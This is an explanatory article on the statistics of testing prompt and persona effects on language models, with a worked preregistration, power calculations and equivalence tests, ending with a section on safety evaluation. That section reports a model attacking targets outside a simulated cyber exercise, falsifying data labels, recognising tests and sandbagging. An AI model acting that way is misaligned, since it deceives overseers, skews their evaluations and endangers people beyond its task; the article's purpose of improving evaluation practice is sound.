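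The researchers tried 11 configurations on 20 models. Some changed the wording, for example by suggesting that polished writing may be a sign of AI or describing a supposed diet programme as promising. Others added worked examples, changed the temperature or presented ten items at once. The researchers counted a manipulation as successful if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs.

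Of the 23 successes on the reviews, 17 (73.9%) failed with the next model released, as did 32 of the 44 successes (72.7%) on the diaries. The 95% intervals are wide, at 54% to 88% for the reviews and 58% to 84% for the diaries.

Most of these comparisons use models that were already available, so Thomas and colleagues also took their own advice and preregistered an experiment on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven manipulations had worked on the model before it, GPT-5.4, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the interval for the failure rate runs from about 49% to 97%, even if we treat the cases as independent. The researchers also disclose that GPT-5.4 was missing from the registered list of earlier models. This doesn't seem to have inflated the failure rate, because all five manipulations that worked on the previous model,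 GPT-5.3 Chat, also failed on Grok 4.20.

### How much protection is that?

The 72.7% failure rate for the diaries is less impressive than it sounds, because 76% of the 184 usable diary results were below the 53% threshold anyway. A manipulation that had worked on one model was therefore about as likely to fail on the next as a configuration chosen at random. This is partly good news, because the private search gained the researcher almost nothing. But many of the original successes may have been luck. If a coin flip decided each of 100 pairs, the second day would be chosen at least 53 times in about 31% of runs, and 69% of those successes would fail on the next run.

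The reviews give clearer evidence that some manipulations carry over. A manipulation that had worked on one model worked on the next in 26% of cases, compared with 12% across all configurations and models. Manipulations carried over more often between Claude models, where four of the eight that worked on one model also worked on the next. A plan that names only one company's models therefore gives less protection.

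The thresholds are also low. Finding three AI reviews in 100 would hardly support a claim that AI writes a large share of them. On the diaries, a result has to reach 59% to be statistically significant, and only two of the 184 did. Neither recurred on the next model, but two cases are too few to show how often a significant result would carry over. Both tasks involve choosing one of two labels, so they provide little evidence about mathematics scores or long written answers.

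Waiting for a new model without registering anything wouldn't give the same protection. Four of the six models released after the registration had at least one configuration that produced a false effect, so a researcher who was free to try different configurations could have found one.

Thomas and colleagues treat a model as a measuring instrument, which is the most important limit on applying their test to claims about personas. The calories in a food diary don't depend on which model estimates them, so a real difference should show up with any competent model. They checked this by resampling the diaries to create real differences of known size, and the next model detected them about as often as the original model did on a second attempt. But a persona effect is a property of the model itself. The improvement Gemini 2.0 Flash showed with a story about a mother's cancer could be real but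 specific to that model, and a test on its successor might wrongly suggest that it was a fluke. The next-model test is better suited to a claim that a cue generally changes scores than to a claim about one model.

### Sealed questions, other teams and every reasonable analysis

To preregister a test of a claim about one model, researchers can develop the prompt on one set of questions, register the plan, and only then open a second set to test the same model. *Before the Choice* (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity could be used to detect an option the model hadn't chosen. The researchers logged every access to a locked set of test cases. When their method failed on that set, they declared it used up so that they couldn't keep adjusting the method until it passed.

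The security of a sealed question set depends on who holds it. *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026) registered a hash of its questions and reference answers, which is a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. The hash can show that nobody altered them later, but not that nobody tried the questions before registration. It is safer for a second team to write the questions and withhold them until the plan is public.

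An independent team can also repeat the whole experiment, as Vaugrante and colleagues did for EmotionPrompt. They have less reason to want the original result and will probably notice different faults in the prompts or scoring. This takes longer, though, and a company may have changed the model in the meantime. Repeating a test on more models is useful but doesn't replace an independent team. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) registered the same claim separately for five models, but one team wrote all the plans and used lessons from the earlier models to set the later standards.

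Researchers can also report every reasonable version of an analysis. Vaccaro did this for anchoring, the tendency of a number mentioned earlier to pull an estimate towards it. Combining nine models with different prompts, questions and rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions. Some showed stronger anchoring than is typical in people, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented their agreement as a robust finding. Thomas and colleagues object that researchers can still choose which versions count as reasonable. Vaccaro's answer is to register the full set in advance, along with a rule for combining the results. That limits the choice, but a team that has already run all the versions privately can still register a favourable set, so registration works best with a new model or sealed questions.

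### A preregistration for a persona claim

Gupta and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 became much less accurate when told it was physically disabled. The hypothetical plan below follows AsPredicted's eight fields and would test whether this still happens. It includes a new model and sealed questions.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Data collected? | No. The main model hasn't been released. We tried six wordings on one current model and attach all the results. |
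| 2. Hypothesis | The persona "a physically disabled person" lowers accuracy by more than two percentage points compared with "a person with a blue front door". The main model is the first general-purpose chat model that Anthropic, Google or OpenAI releases to the public after registration, excluding small and specialised versions. |
| 3. Outcome | The percentage of all questions answered correctly, counting refusals as wrong. We will also report refusals separately. |
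| 4. Conditions | The two personas and no persona, with the attached prompts and settings. Every question starts a new conversation. |
| 5. Analysis | The difference between the two personas, compared question by question, with a 95% interval. We will accept the hypothesis if the whole interval shows a loss of more than two points, reject it if the whole interval shows a smaller loss or a gain, and otherwise call the result inconclusive. |
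| 6. Exclusions | None. We will rerun an unreadable answer once and then count it as wrong. If over 10% of answers without a persona are unreadable, we will move to the next eligible model. |
| 7. Sample size | 2,000 multiple-choice science questions, written by another team and sealed until the main model is released. |
| 8. Other | We will also run the sealed questions on the current model from field 1, publish every reply, and report the planned analysis even if we change it. |

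The blue front door is an irrelevant detail that carries no stereotype. The rule for abandoning a model uses only the answers without a persona, so the researchers can't drop a model because they dislike the persona's effect. The number of questions should come from a sample-size calculation.

Running the sealed questions on both models makes a null result easier to interpret. If the disabled persona lowers accuracy on the current model but not on the new one, the effect is probably real but specific to the current model. If it lowers accuracy on neither model, and both intervals are narrow, the effect in the early trials was probably due to chance or to the particular questions used.

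## What would a sound test of a context effect look like?

In a sound test, researchers ask each model the same few thousand questions with the cue and with a closely matched control. They word the cue in many ways and decide in advance what size of effect would be too small to matter. The hypothetical experiment below tests the claim that a persona of low social status lowers models' accuracy in science. The researchers would preregister the plan and use a new model or sealed questions.

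### What the experiment estimates

The experiment estimates how many percentage points of accuracy a model loses or gains when a low-status persona replaces an irrelevant one. The researchers must also say which questions this average covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. NIST, the US standards agency that published the work, notes in its summary, *New Report*, that two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider set. A claim about "science accuracy" concerns the wider set. Likewise, a claim about "low-status personas" extends beyond any single description of an imaginary person. This experiment is therefore meant to support conclusions about science questions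 and low-status personas in general, but only for six named models.

The researchers set the smallest effect that matters at two percentage points. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, losing two points means 320 errors per 1,000 questions instead of 300. Harmless rewording can have nearly as large an effect. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that average accuracy on MMLU varied by 1.4 points across four equivalent prompts, from 83.9% to 85.3%. A hospital might reasonably choose a stricter limit. If neither theory nor practical use suggests a limit, Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends the smallest effect that the researchers have the resources to detect. This choice makes a study feasible, but it doesn't show that a smaller effect would be harmless.

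### Personas and controls

The researchers write 20 low-status personas, such as "You are a night cleaner who rents a room above a shop." They pair each one with an irrelevant identity of the same length and form, such as "You are a tall person who keeps an umbrella by the door." Some personas mention a job, others income or housing. None mentions schooling or asks the model to imitate the person's knowledge, because that could lead the model to get questions wrong on purpose. Jobs still hint at schooling, which is one reason only some personas mention them.

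If a study uses only one wording, adding questions can't make up for an unlucky choice. Suppose the persona's true effect varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A study with one wording then has a standard error of at least 1.5 points for the average effect, even with a million questions. With 20 wordings, the standard error from wording falls to 1.5/√20 ≈ 0.34 points. Messing demonstrated the problem with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. With 2,000 comparisons, ordinary 95% intervals from one grading model and one prompt contained the average over all the graders and prompts only 78% of the time. They contained it more often with 100 comparisons, because more data narrowed the interval around the result of that one setup. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* describes a similar mistake in brain experiments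 that use a few pictures or words.

Two more conditions help to explain any loss in performance. One replaces the persona with neutral text of the same length in the same position, and the other presents only the question. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) used a placebo similar to the neutral text for simulated financial agents. Repeating an agent's persona instructions at every step changed its behaviour, but repeating equally long regulatory text had little effect. The content of the instructions therefore mattered more than the added length.

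A sound test should match the length of the prompts but not the replies. Ji and colleagues point out that personas make replies longer. If a low-status persona leads a model to reason less and therefore make more mistakes, adjusting for reply length would remove part of the effect the experiment is supposed to measure.

A sound test would also check that the experiment can detect a difference when there is one. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, compared a model with itself, which should give a difference of zero, and then with versions that had received known amounts of harmful training. The researchers can similarly run the irrelevant identities twice and compare the results. They can also add heavy typos to 1,000 of the questions, since typos lowered the accuracy of even the strongest models in *Brittlebench*. If the experiment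 doesn't detect an effect from the typos, failing to find a persona effect is only weak evidence that there is none.

Kaplan's results are also a reason to decide in advance whether the model will reason before answering. A small Qwen model hardly changed its answers after training on medical advice that was up to three-quarters harmful, if it reasoned first. With reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Reasoning might also hide the effect of a persona, so the researchers could repeat the experiment with reasoning off.

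### Refusals and unreadable answers

Doudkin (2025), in *LLMs on Drugs*, reported that GPT-5-mini's accuracy on 100 school science questions fell from 45% to 10% when the prompt told it to act drunk. Doudkin attributes much of the drop to replies that no longer followed the required answer format. The choice of scoring software can matter as much. When Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the rule for extracting answers from one model's replies, the model's score on the GSM8K mathematics questions rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

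The researchers therefore fix these rules before collecting data:

- Every prompt requests the same answer format. Messing had to exclude a fifth MMLU prompt that didn't ask for a letter, because many replies broke off before giving an answer.
- If the software can't read a reply, a person who doesn't know the condition looks for the answer.
- A refusal, or a reply without an answer, counts as wrong. The researchers also report refusals separately.

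### Why every question appears in every condition

A sound test gives the low-status persona and the irrelevant identity the same questions, because otherwise one of them might get an easier set. It then compares the two results on each question, as in the experiment by Joshi and colleagues, and only the questions where the results differ matter.

Suppose a model answers 1,950 questions in both conditions, and its result changes on 195 of them. With the low-status persona, it loses 117 correct answers and gains 78, a net loss of 39, or two points. McNemar's test asks how surprising this imbalance would be if losses and gains were equally likely:

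$$z = \frac{117-78}{\sqrt{117+78}} \approx 2.8,$$

which corresponds to p ≈ 0.005. With separate sets of 1,950 questions, the same two-point gap would give z ≈ 1.4 and p ≈ 0.17.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends a one-sided version of this test to check whether a model has deteriorated. A two-sided test is better here, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with Suresh's low-status personas. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the "exact conditional" method of calculating the p-value is noticeably less likely to detect a real difference than the usual approximation.

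Every attempt starts a new conversation, so the model's earlier answers aren't in its context. The researchers also run the attempts from all conditions mixed together in random order. If they finished one condition before starting the next, an unannounced model update in between could look like an effect of the persona.

### How many questions?

Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size. For 80% power and a 5% significance level, the formula in Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, comes down to

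$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times V}{\delta^2},$$

where *n* is the number of questions per condition, δ is the difference to detect, and *V* is the variance of the difference in score for one question.

If each condition uses a separate set of questions and accuracy is 70%, the variances of the two conditions add, so *V* = 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Detecting a difference of two percentage points then requires 7.85 × 0.42/0.02² ≈ 8,200 questions per condition, or about 16,500 in total.

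When both conditions use the same questions, each question's score changes by −1, 0 or +1. If one score in ten changes, the average squared change is 0.10. Subtracting the square of the average change gives *V* = 0.10 − 0.02² = 0.0996, so the researchers need only about 1,950 questions.

The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and the number of questions needed depends heavily on it. Singh measured how often compressing a model changed whether an answer was correct. The median rate was 14% on MMLU but 4.8% on GPQA, which is harder. At 14%, detecting a two-point change in accuracy would take about 2,700 questions. A pilot study with a few hundred questions would give a better estimate of the rate for personas.

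Solving the formula for δ gives the smallest effect that an existing benchmark can reliably detect. GPQA Diamond, which Meincke and colleagues used to test threats and tips, has 198 questions:

$$\delta = 2.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.10}{198}} \approx 0.063,$$

or about six points. If the persona lowered accuracy by two points, a study of this size would usually miss it.

The hypothetical experiment uses 3,000 questions because differences between wordings add to the error, and because showing that an effect is negligible takes more data than detecting one.

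### More runs or more questions?

Asking each question several times reduces the randomness in a model's answers but not the luck in the choice of questions. With *K* runs per question, the smallest detectable difference is

$$\delta = 2.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + (\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)/K}{n}},$$

where ω² is how much the true difference varies between questions, and σ² is the variation between runs in each condition. More runs shrink only the σ² terms, while more questions shrink everything.

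Miller works through an example with 198 questions. Running them ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points, and unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6. Asking ten times as many questions once each would take the same number of responses as ten runs and lower it to 4.2.

Repeated runs can still help a lot. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that in paired comparisons of language models, variation between runs is usually larger than variation between questions. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, combining pairing with averaging over runs reduced the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between two and four. Repeated runs may help even more when the same model answers with two personas, because the persona may have a similar effect on most questions. But if run-to-run variation makes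 up 60% of the variance in the persona experiment, even unlimited runs on 198 questions could not reliably detect an effect smaller than about four points, which is twice the effect that matters.

An effect size calculated across runs can't be read like one calculated across questions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports effect sizes above 30 for one comparison because it calculated d from three runs whose overall scores were nearly identical. The paper warns against interpreting these as ordinary effect sizes and acknowledges that comparing the 5,000 individual problems would have been a stronger design.

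Lowering the temperature is not a good way to remove the randomness either. Miller shows that if a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, lowering the temperature can make it always get the first right and the second wrong. The runs then agree, but scores vary more from question to question.

### The mixed model

A mixed model, the kind of regression that Zheng and colleagues used for their 162 roles, can allow for differences between questions, wordings and language models at once. For the comparison between the low-status persona and the irrelevant identity, it can take the form

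$$Y = \alpha + u_q + u_w + u_m + L\,(\beta + v_q + v_w + v_m) + \varepsilon.$$

*Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *L* is 1 for the low-status persona and 0 for the irrelevant identity, so β is the persona's average effect. The *u* terms allow for differences in accuracy between questions, pairs of wordings and language models that are the same in both conditions. The *v* terms allow the persona's effect to vary between questions, wordings and language models, and ε is the remaining randomness. Treating the questions, wordings and models as random factors means regarding them as samples from larger collections.

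Leaving out the *v* terms can make the results look too certain. Joshi and colleagues included only *u* terms, for questions and models, in their mixed model of praise and threats. So did *AMEL* (2026), which examined how earlier messages bias a model's judgements. This adjusts for some models being better overall, but it doesn't fully reflect the uncertainty that arises if a cue helps one model and harms another.

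Because *Y* can only be 0 or 1, Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized version, which keeps predicted accuracy between 0% and 100%. It can give narrower intervals than simple averages do, but it relies on more assumptions. The researchers would have to convert its estimate into percentage points to compare it with their two-point limit.

Whether to treat models as random is disputed. Messing treats questions and wordings as random but models as fixed, because researchers choose models deliberately and seldom want to generalise to all of them. Six models also give an imprecise estimate of the effect for models in general. If the persona's true effect varies between models with a standard deviation of two points, the 95% interval extends at least 2.1 points on either side of the estimate, however many questions the researchers ask. They therefore treat the six models as fixed for the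 main result, replacing *u*ₘ and *v*ₘ with a separate estimate for each model. They report the version with random models alongside it.

### Clustered standard errors

Clustered standard errors are a simpler check on the mixed model. The researchers randomly assign each question to one of the 20 pairs of wordings, with 150 questions per pair, and use that pair for the question in all six models. This produces 3,000 × 6 = 18,000 comparisons between the low-status persona and the irrelevant identity. These comparisons are not independent, because all six models may get the same question wrong, and an unusually harsh persona may lower the scores on all 150 of its questions.

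If *d* is the change in score in one comparison, and the comparisons fall into clusters *c*, the clustered standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster and then squares the total, so deviations in the same direction contribute a lot, while unrelated ones mostly cancel out.

Treating all 18,000 comparisons as independent would give a standard error of 0.24 points. Clustering by question raises it to 0.29 if the changes in any two models have a correlation of 0.1. Clustering by wording raises it to about 0.44, and also accounts for correlation within questions, because each question belongs to only one pair of wordings. Assuming independence would therefore produce an interval little more than half as wide as it should be. On DROP, a reading benchmark in which many questions share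 a passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

With only 20 clusters, a 95% interval should extend 2.09 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of the usual 1.96. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) can run paired and clustered comparisons on the results of common benchmark tools.

### Correcting for several tests

The main test is of the average effect across the six models. This is a single test, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers also test each model separately, which gives them six chances of a false positive.

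Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive across the six tests at or below 5%. The researchers sort the six p-values and compare the smallest with 0.05/6 ≈ 0.008. If it is below that, they compare the next one with 0.05/5 = 0.01, then the next with 0.05/4, and so on. They stop at the first p-value that misses its threshold and treat it and all the remaining ones as not significant.

### How to support a claim of no effect

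Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal. Almost all of them based this conclusion on a non-significant result, which a small study can easily produce even if the effect is real. Researchers can instead use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter.

The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests. For the persona, one checks whether the data rule out a loss of two points or more, and the other checks whether they rule out a gain of two points or more. If both are significant at the 5% level, the effect is equivalent to zero for practical purposes. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −2 and +2. The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% on its own side.

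Combining this with an ordinary significance test gives the four outcomes that Lakens describes.

| Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within two points? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No effect worth caring about |
| Yes | Yes | An effect, but too small to matter |
| Yes | No | An effect that may be large enough to matter |
| No | No | Undecided |

If the persona has no effect at all, Lakens's formula gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence:

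$$n = \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2 \times 0.10}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}140.$$

Singh uses 0.84 in place of 1.282, which would reduce the number of questions to about 1,550. But the estimate can miss the target range on either side, so 1,550 questions give only a 60% chance of success. Variation between wordings makes even 2,140 questions too few for this experiment. With 3,000 questions and 20 pairs of wordings, the chance is about 80% for each model.

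Researchers have to choose the limit before seeing the results, or they could always choose one just wide enough for the test to succeed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculated its limits from the data, so it claims only to exclude effects above a certain size and doesn't claim equivalence. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none had stated a numerical limit in advance.

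### A worked result

Suppose the experiment produces these invented results, averaged over the six models.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question only | 72.1% |
| Neutral text | 71.6% |
| Irrelevant identity | 70.7% |
| Irrelevant identity, second run | 70.8% |
| Low-status persona | 70.0% |

Both checks give the expected results. Scores under the irrelevant identities are almost the same both times, and typos lower accuracy by 5.8 points on the 1,000 questions where the researchers added them.

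The low-status persona lowers the model's score by 2.1 points compared with the bare question (95% interval about −3.0 to −1.2), but telling the model it is a tall person with an umbrella also lowers the score by 1.4 points. A researcher who compared the low-status persona only with the bare question might attribute the whole loss to status and conclude that low status makes models worse at science.

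In the planned comparison with the irrelevant identities, low status lowers accuracy by 0.7 points. Out of 18,000 comparisons, 963 correct answers were lost and 837 gained. The average effects of the 20 pairs of wordings have a standard deviation of 1.97 points, so the standard error is 1.97/√20 ≈ 0.44. The 95% interval runs from −1.6 to 0.2 and includes zero, while the 90% interval runs from −1.5 to 0.1 and lies within two points of zero. Any average effect of low status across these six models is therefore too small to matter.

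The results for the individual models, each with a standard error of 0.67, show that this average hides an exception.

| Model | Effect of low status (points) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2 | −1.4 to 1.0 |
| B | +0.3 | −0.9 to 1.5 |
| C | −0.3 | −1.5 to 0.9 |
| D | +0.5 | −0.7 to 1.7 |
| E | +0.1 | −1.1 to 1.3 |
| F | −4.6 | −5.8 to −3.4 |

Models A to E each pass the equivalence test, even after Holm's correction. Model F does worse with the low-status persona. Its p-value is far below 0.008, and its 95% interval, −6.0 to −3.2, lies entirely beyond the two-point limit. If the researchers treat the six models as a random sample, Model F's result widens the 90% interval for the average effect to at least −2.3 to 0.9, so they can't claim that the low-status persona is harmless for models in general.

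Model F's loss of 4.6 points is a net loss of 138 correct answers. Refusals account for 108 of these, because with the low-status persona the model refused 140 questions, 108 of which it had answered correctly with the irrelevant identity. The other 30 amount to a change of −1 point, with a 90% interval of about −2.2 to 0.2. It is unclear whether the persona makes model F worse at the questions it does answer, because this interval includes zero but also extends past the two-point limit. If the true loss on those questions is one point, the researchers would need nearly three times as many questions and wordings for an 80% chance of showing that it is less than two points.

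## What should a safety evaluator conclude from a new claim?

A claim supported by only one small study is often more likely to be false than true, even if the result is statistically significant. Someone deciding whether to add a cue to a chatbot's instructions therefore has reason to wait for a better study. An evaluator checking whether a model could do something dangerous may have to act sooner, because one prompt that gets the model to do it can matter even if a hundred others fail.

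### How far should one study change our minds?

Suppose researchers test 1,000 claims that some cue changes accuracy, and 100 of the claims are true. If each study has 30% power and a 5% significance threshold, they will detect 30 of the real effects, and about 45 of the 900 false claims will also produce a significant result. So about 40% of the significant results (30 of 75) will come from true claims.

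The calculation is easier to reuse with odds, meaning the number of true claims for each false one:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{power}}{\text{threshold}} = \frac{1}{9} \times \frac{0.30}{0.05} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

Odds of 2 to 3 are a probability of 40%. The study should therefore raise our probability for the claim from 10% to 40%, which is a large increase but still leaves the claim more likely false than true.

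Suppose that five teams test each claim independently, and readers hear only about the best result. A real effect has an 83% chance of producing at least one significant result (1 − 0.7⁵), and a false claim has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵). Readers will hear of significant results for about 83 real effects and 204 false claims, so 29% of the claims they hear about are true. If one team instead tries five prompts on the same questions, its attempts are not independent, and the share of true claims will usually lie between 29% and 40%.

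The formula comes from *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005), which also accounts for bias. If researchers turn one in ten null results positive, for instance by changing the analysis, the 40% falls to 22%. The paper mentions artificial intelligence as a field where methods were still experimental and researchers reported only the "best" results.

The table shows how likely a significant result is to be true under other assumptions.

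| Share of such claims that are true | One study, 30% power | Best of five such studies | One study, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 7% | 27% |
| 10% | 40% | 29% | 67% |
| 33% | 75% | 65% | 90% |
| 50% | 86% | 79% | 95% |

Replication Index criticizes Ioannidis for presenting hypothetical scenarios without data showing that most findings are false. The same objection applies to this table, because nobody knows what share of claims about prompts are true. An evaluator who starts by assuming that 10% are true will draw a very different conclusion from the same paper than one who assumes 50%.

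A good second study helps a lot to settle such a disagreement. Suppose a claim has a 40% probability of being true and an independent team repeats the experiment with 90% power. The probability rises to 92% if the team succeeds and falls to 7% if it fails. A failed replication with 30% power would lower the probability only to 33%.

### How often do published results replicate?

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) repeated studies from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Of these papers, 49.3% replicated (interval 43.8% to 54.7%), meaning that the new result was significant and followed the original pattern. The rate for psychology was 49.0%. In an earlier project, Nosek and colleagues matched the original results of only 39% of 100 psychology papers (The New York Times, 2026).

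With a replication rate of 49%, some of the claims that failed to replicate may still be true. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, or from about d = 0.5 to d = 0.2 for two groups of equal size. The replications had excellent power to detect effects as large as the original ones, but much less power to detect effects this much smaller. At their median sample size of 545, a study would miss a true correlation of 0.10 about a third of the time. The replication rate also depends on the definition of success, and ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across the 13 definitions that Tyner and colleagues compared.

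These figures may not fit research on language models. The project included only positive claims based on human data, mostly from fairly prominent journals. Papers on prompts often appear online without peer review, and researchers can try many prompts in an afternoon, which should lower the rate. But they can also collect thousands of answers cheaply, which should raise it. It's also less clear what counts as a replication, because repeating the same questions on the same model can reproduce a fluke, and a real effect may not appear in a newer model.

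A better starting point is how similar cues have performed in earlier tests. None of the 162 roles that Zheng and colleagues tested was significantly better than no role, so an evaluator should start with a probability well below 50% that a new expert role improves factual accuracy. The evaluator could reasonably start well above 50% for a claim that strange formatting lowers a small model's score.

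### The average effect and the most a model can do

A company that wants to know whether giving its chatbot an expert role will help customers needs the average effect, because people will ask the chatbot all sorts of questions. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could carry out a serious cyberattack needs the best result from any reasonable elicitation, which is the search for prompts, tools or training that bring out the most a model can do.

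The average gain across prompts can be much smaller than the gain from the best prompt. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on a set of hazardous tasks. The model completes 10% of the tasks with no added prompt and with each of the first 19 prompts, but 40% with the last one. The average gain is only 1.5 percentage points, which would pass an equivalence test with a two-point limit. But the model can complete 40% of the tasks, and anyone who wants to misuse it needs only the last prompt.

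What counts as reasonable elicitation depends on who might misuse the model. Anyone with the right equipment can retrain a model whose parameters are public, so a test of such a model should include retraining. If people can reach a model only through a company's service, prompts and tools matter more, though the evaluator may also have to consider theft of the parameters. Even thorough elicitation can miss abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on abilities and risks released with the model, describes the model's capability scores as a lower bound, because other prompts, further training or longer attempts might bring out more.

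Averages can also hide rare but serious behavior. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation and checked whether it attacked anyone outside the exercise. According to OpenAI, it did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The clearer wording reduced the rate from 12% to 0.4%, which is a large context effect, but at the lower rate 100,000 runs would still include about 400 attacks.

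Small tests can miss rare behavior. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. At that rate, there is an 84% chance that a test of 100 runs would include no falsified labels.

### What a refusal means in a test of danger

The persona experiment in the previous section counted refusals as wrong answers. That is reasonable for measuring how useful a model is, but less so for testing dangerous knowledge, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it correctly.

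OpenAI reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra on a 60-question test of practical knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. The model answered 63.3% of the questions correctly. When OpenAI also counted refusals and incomplete safe answers as successes, the score rose to 90%. The warning threshold, based on experts' answers, is 80%.

The model would therefore cross the threshold if it could correctly answer at least 10 of the 16 questions it avoided. This is plausible, since it got 38 of the other 44 right, but the 16 may have been harder. If it could only guess among the four options, it would get about 4 of the 16 right. On another test, about errors in laboratory procedures, the score was 41.4% without the adjustment and 45.4% with it. Both are below that test's threshold of 54%, so the refusals don't change the conclusion.

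Evaluators can avoid this guesswork by testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test with the safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. Both models found their own way into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted weaknesses. AISI warns that the results don't reflect how the public versions perform, since those have safeguards on.

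SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares versions of the same model with different safeguards, including one with no biological safeguards. An early version without the separate filters that normally surround the model rarely refused one set of dangerous requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Every version with full safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so testing only the public setup would have missed the weakness.

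### Why the best prompt needs fresh questions

To find the most a model can do, evaluators have to try many prompts and pick the best, but luck inflates the best score. If an evaluator considers a 25% success rate dangerous, the best of 50 prompts could reach that level on a 200-question test even if the true rate with every prompt is only 20%.

The evaluator should therefore set aside some questions before the search and use them only to confirm the result. On 200 new questions, the lucky prompt will score about 20%, while a prompt whose true accuracy is 35% will score about 35%. Retesting the top five or so prompts is worthwhile because the best one may have had bad luck in the first round. If none of them scores high again, the evaluator no longer has evidence of a high ceiling but hasn't shown that the ceiling is low.

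How much confirmation a success needs also depends on the task. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 94% chance of getting a question right at least once in ten attempts, so one correct answer in ten is very weak evidence of ability. Breaking into a realistic network takes a long series of correct steps that a model is very unlikely to guess, so a single success is strong evidence unless the model had seen the solution in training or found an unintended shortcut in the test.

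Developers also have a commercial reason to search for high scores. Fortune (2026) reports that some experts wondered whether OpenAI had rerun evaluations under different conditions to maximise GPT-6 Astra's scores, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". Reuel and Hardy, two Stanford researchers, complained that OpenAI hadn't said how many questions one of its tests contained. Without that number, readers can't work out how much of a high score might be luck.

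### Low scores on tests that a model recognises

Sandbagging means that a model scores below its capability on a test, either in response to a cue or strategically. A persona can cause it by making the model act less capable than it is. The more worrying possibility is that a model hides a dangerous ability so that its developer will release it with weaker safeguards.

Current models can underperform when told to. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. This doesn't show that the model would underperform without being asked, but OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect any covert attempt to do so.

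To sandbag strategically, a model would normally have to recognise that it was being tested, and models often do. In Apollo Research's tests, GPT-6 Astra mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at maximum effort. These figures probably understate how often the models recognise tests, because a model can do so without writing it down. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

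A model may recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. OpenAI examined this using 54,218 coding tasks based on its employees' real work. GPT-6 Astra took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model had mentioned being tested, the reduction was about 57%. So the improvement doesn't seem to depend on the tasks where a model mentioned being tested, though it could still depend on a model recognising a test without saying so.

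Recognizing a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. If a model correctly concludes that a network is simulated, it may attack targets that it would leave alone in reality. AISI said it wasn't clear how much this had influenced GPT-6 Astra's attacks in the simulated challenges. However, models have broken into real systems after wrongly concluding that those systems were simulated, so evaluators can't simply dismiss attacks in simulations.

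On tests of ability, high scores are easier to trust than low ones, because a model can hide an ability it has but can't fake one it lacks unless it cheats or has seen the answers. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests and worries that it may have been sandbagging. More refusals or chance could also explain a small drop, and an evaluator can't tell which explanation is right from the score alone.

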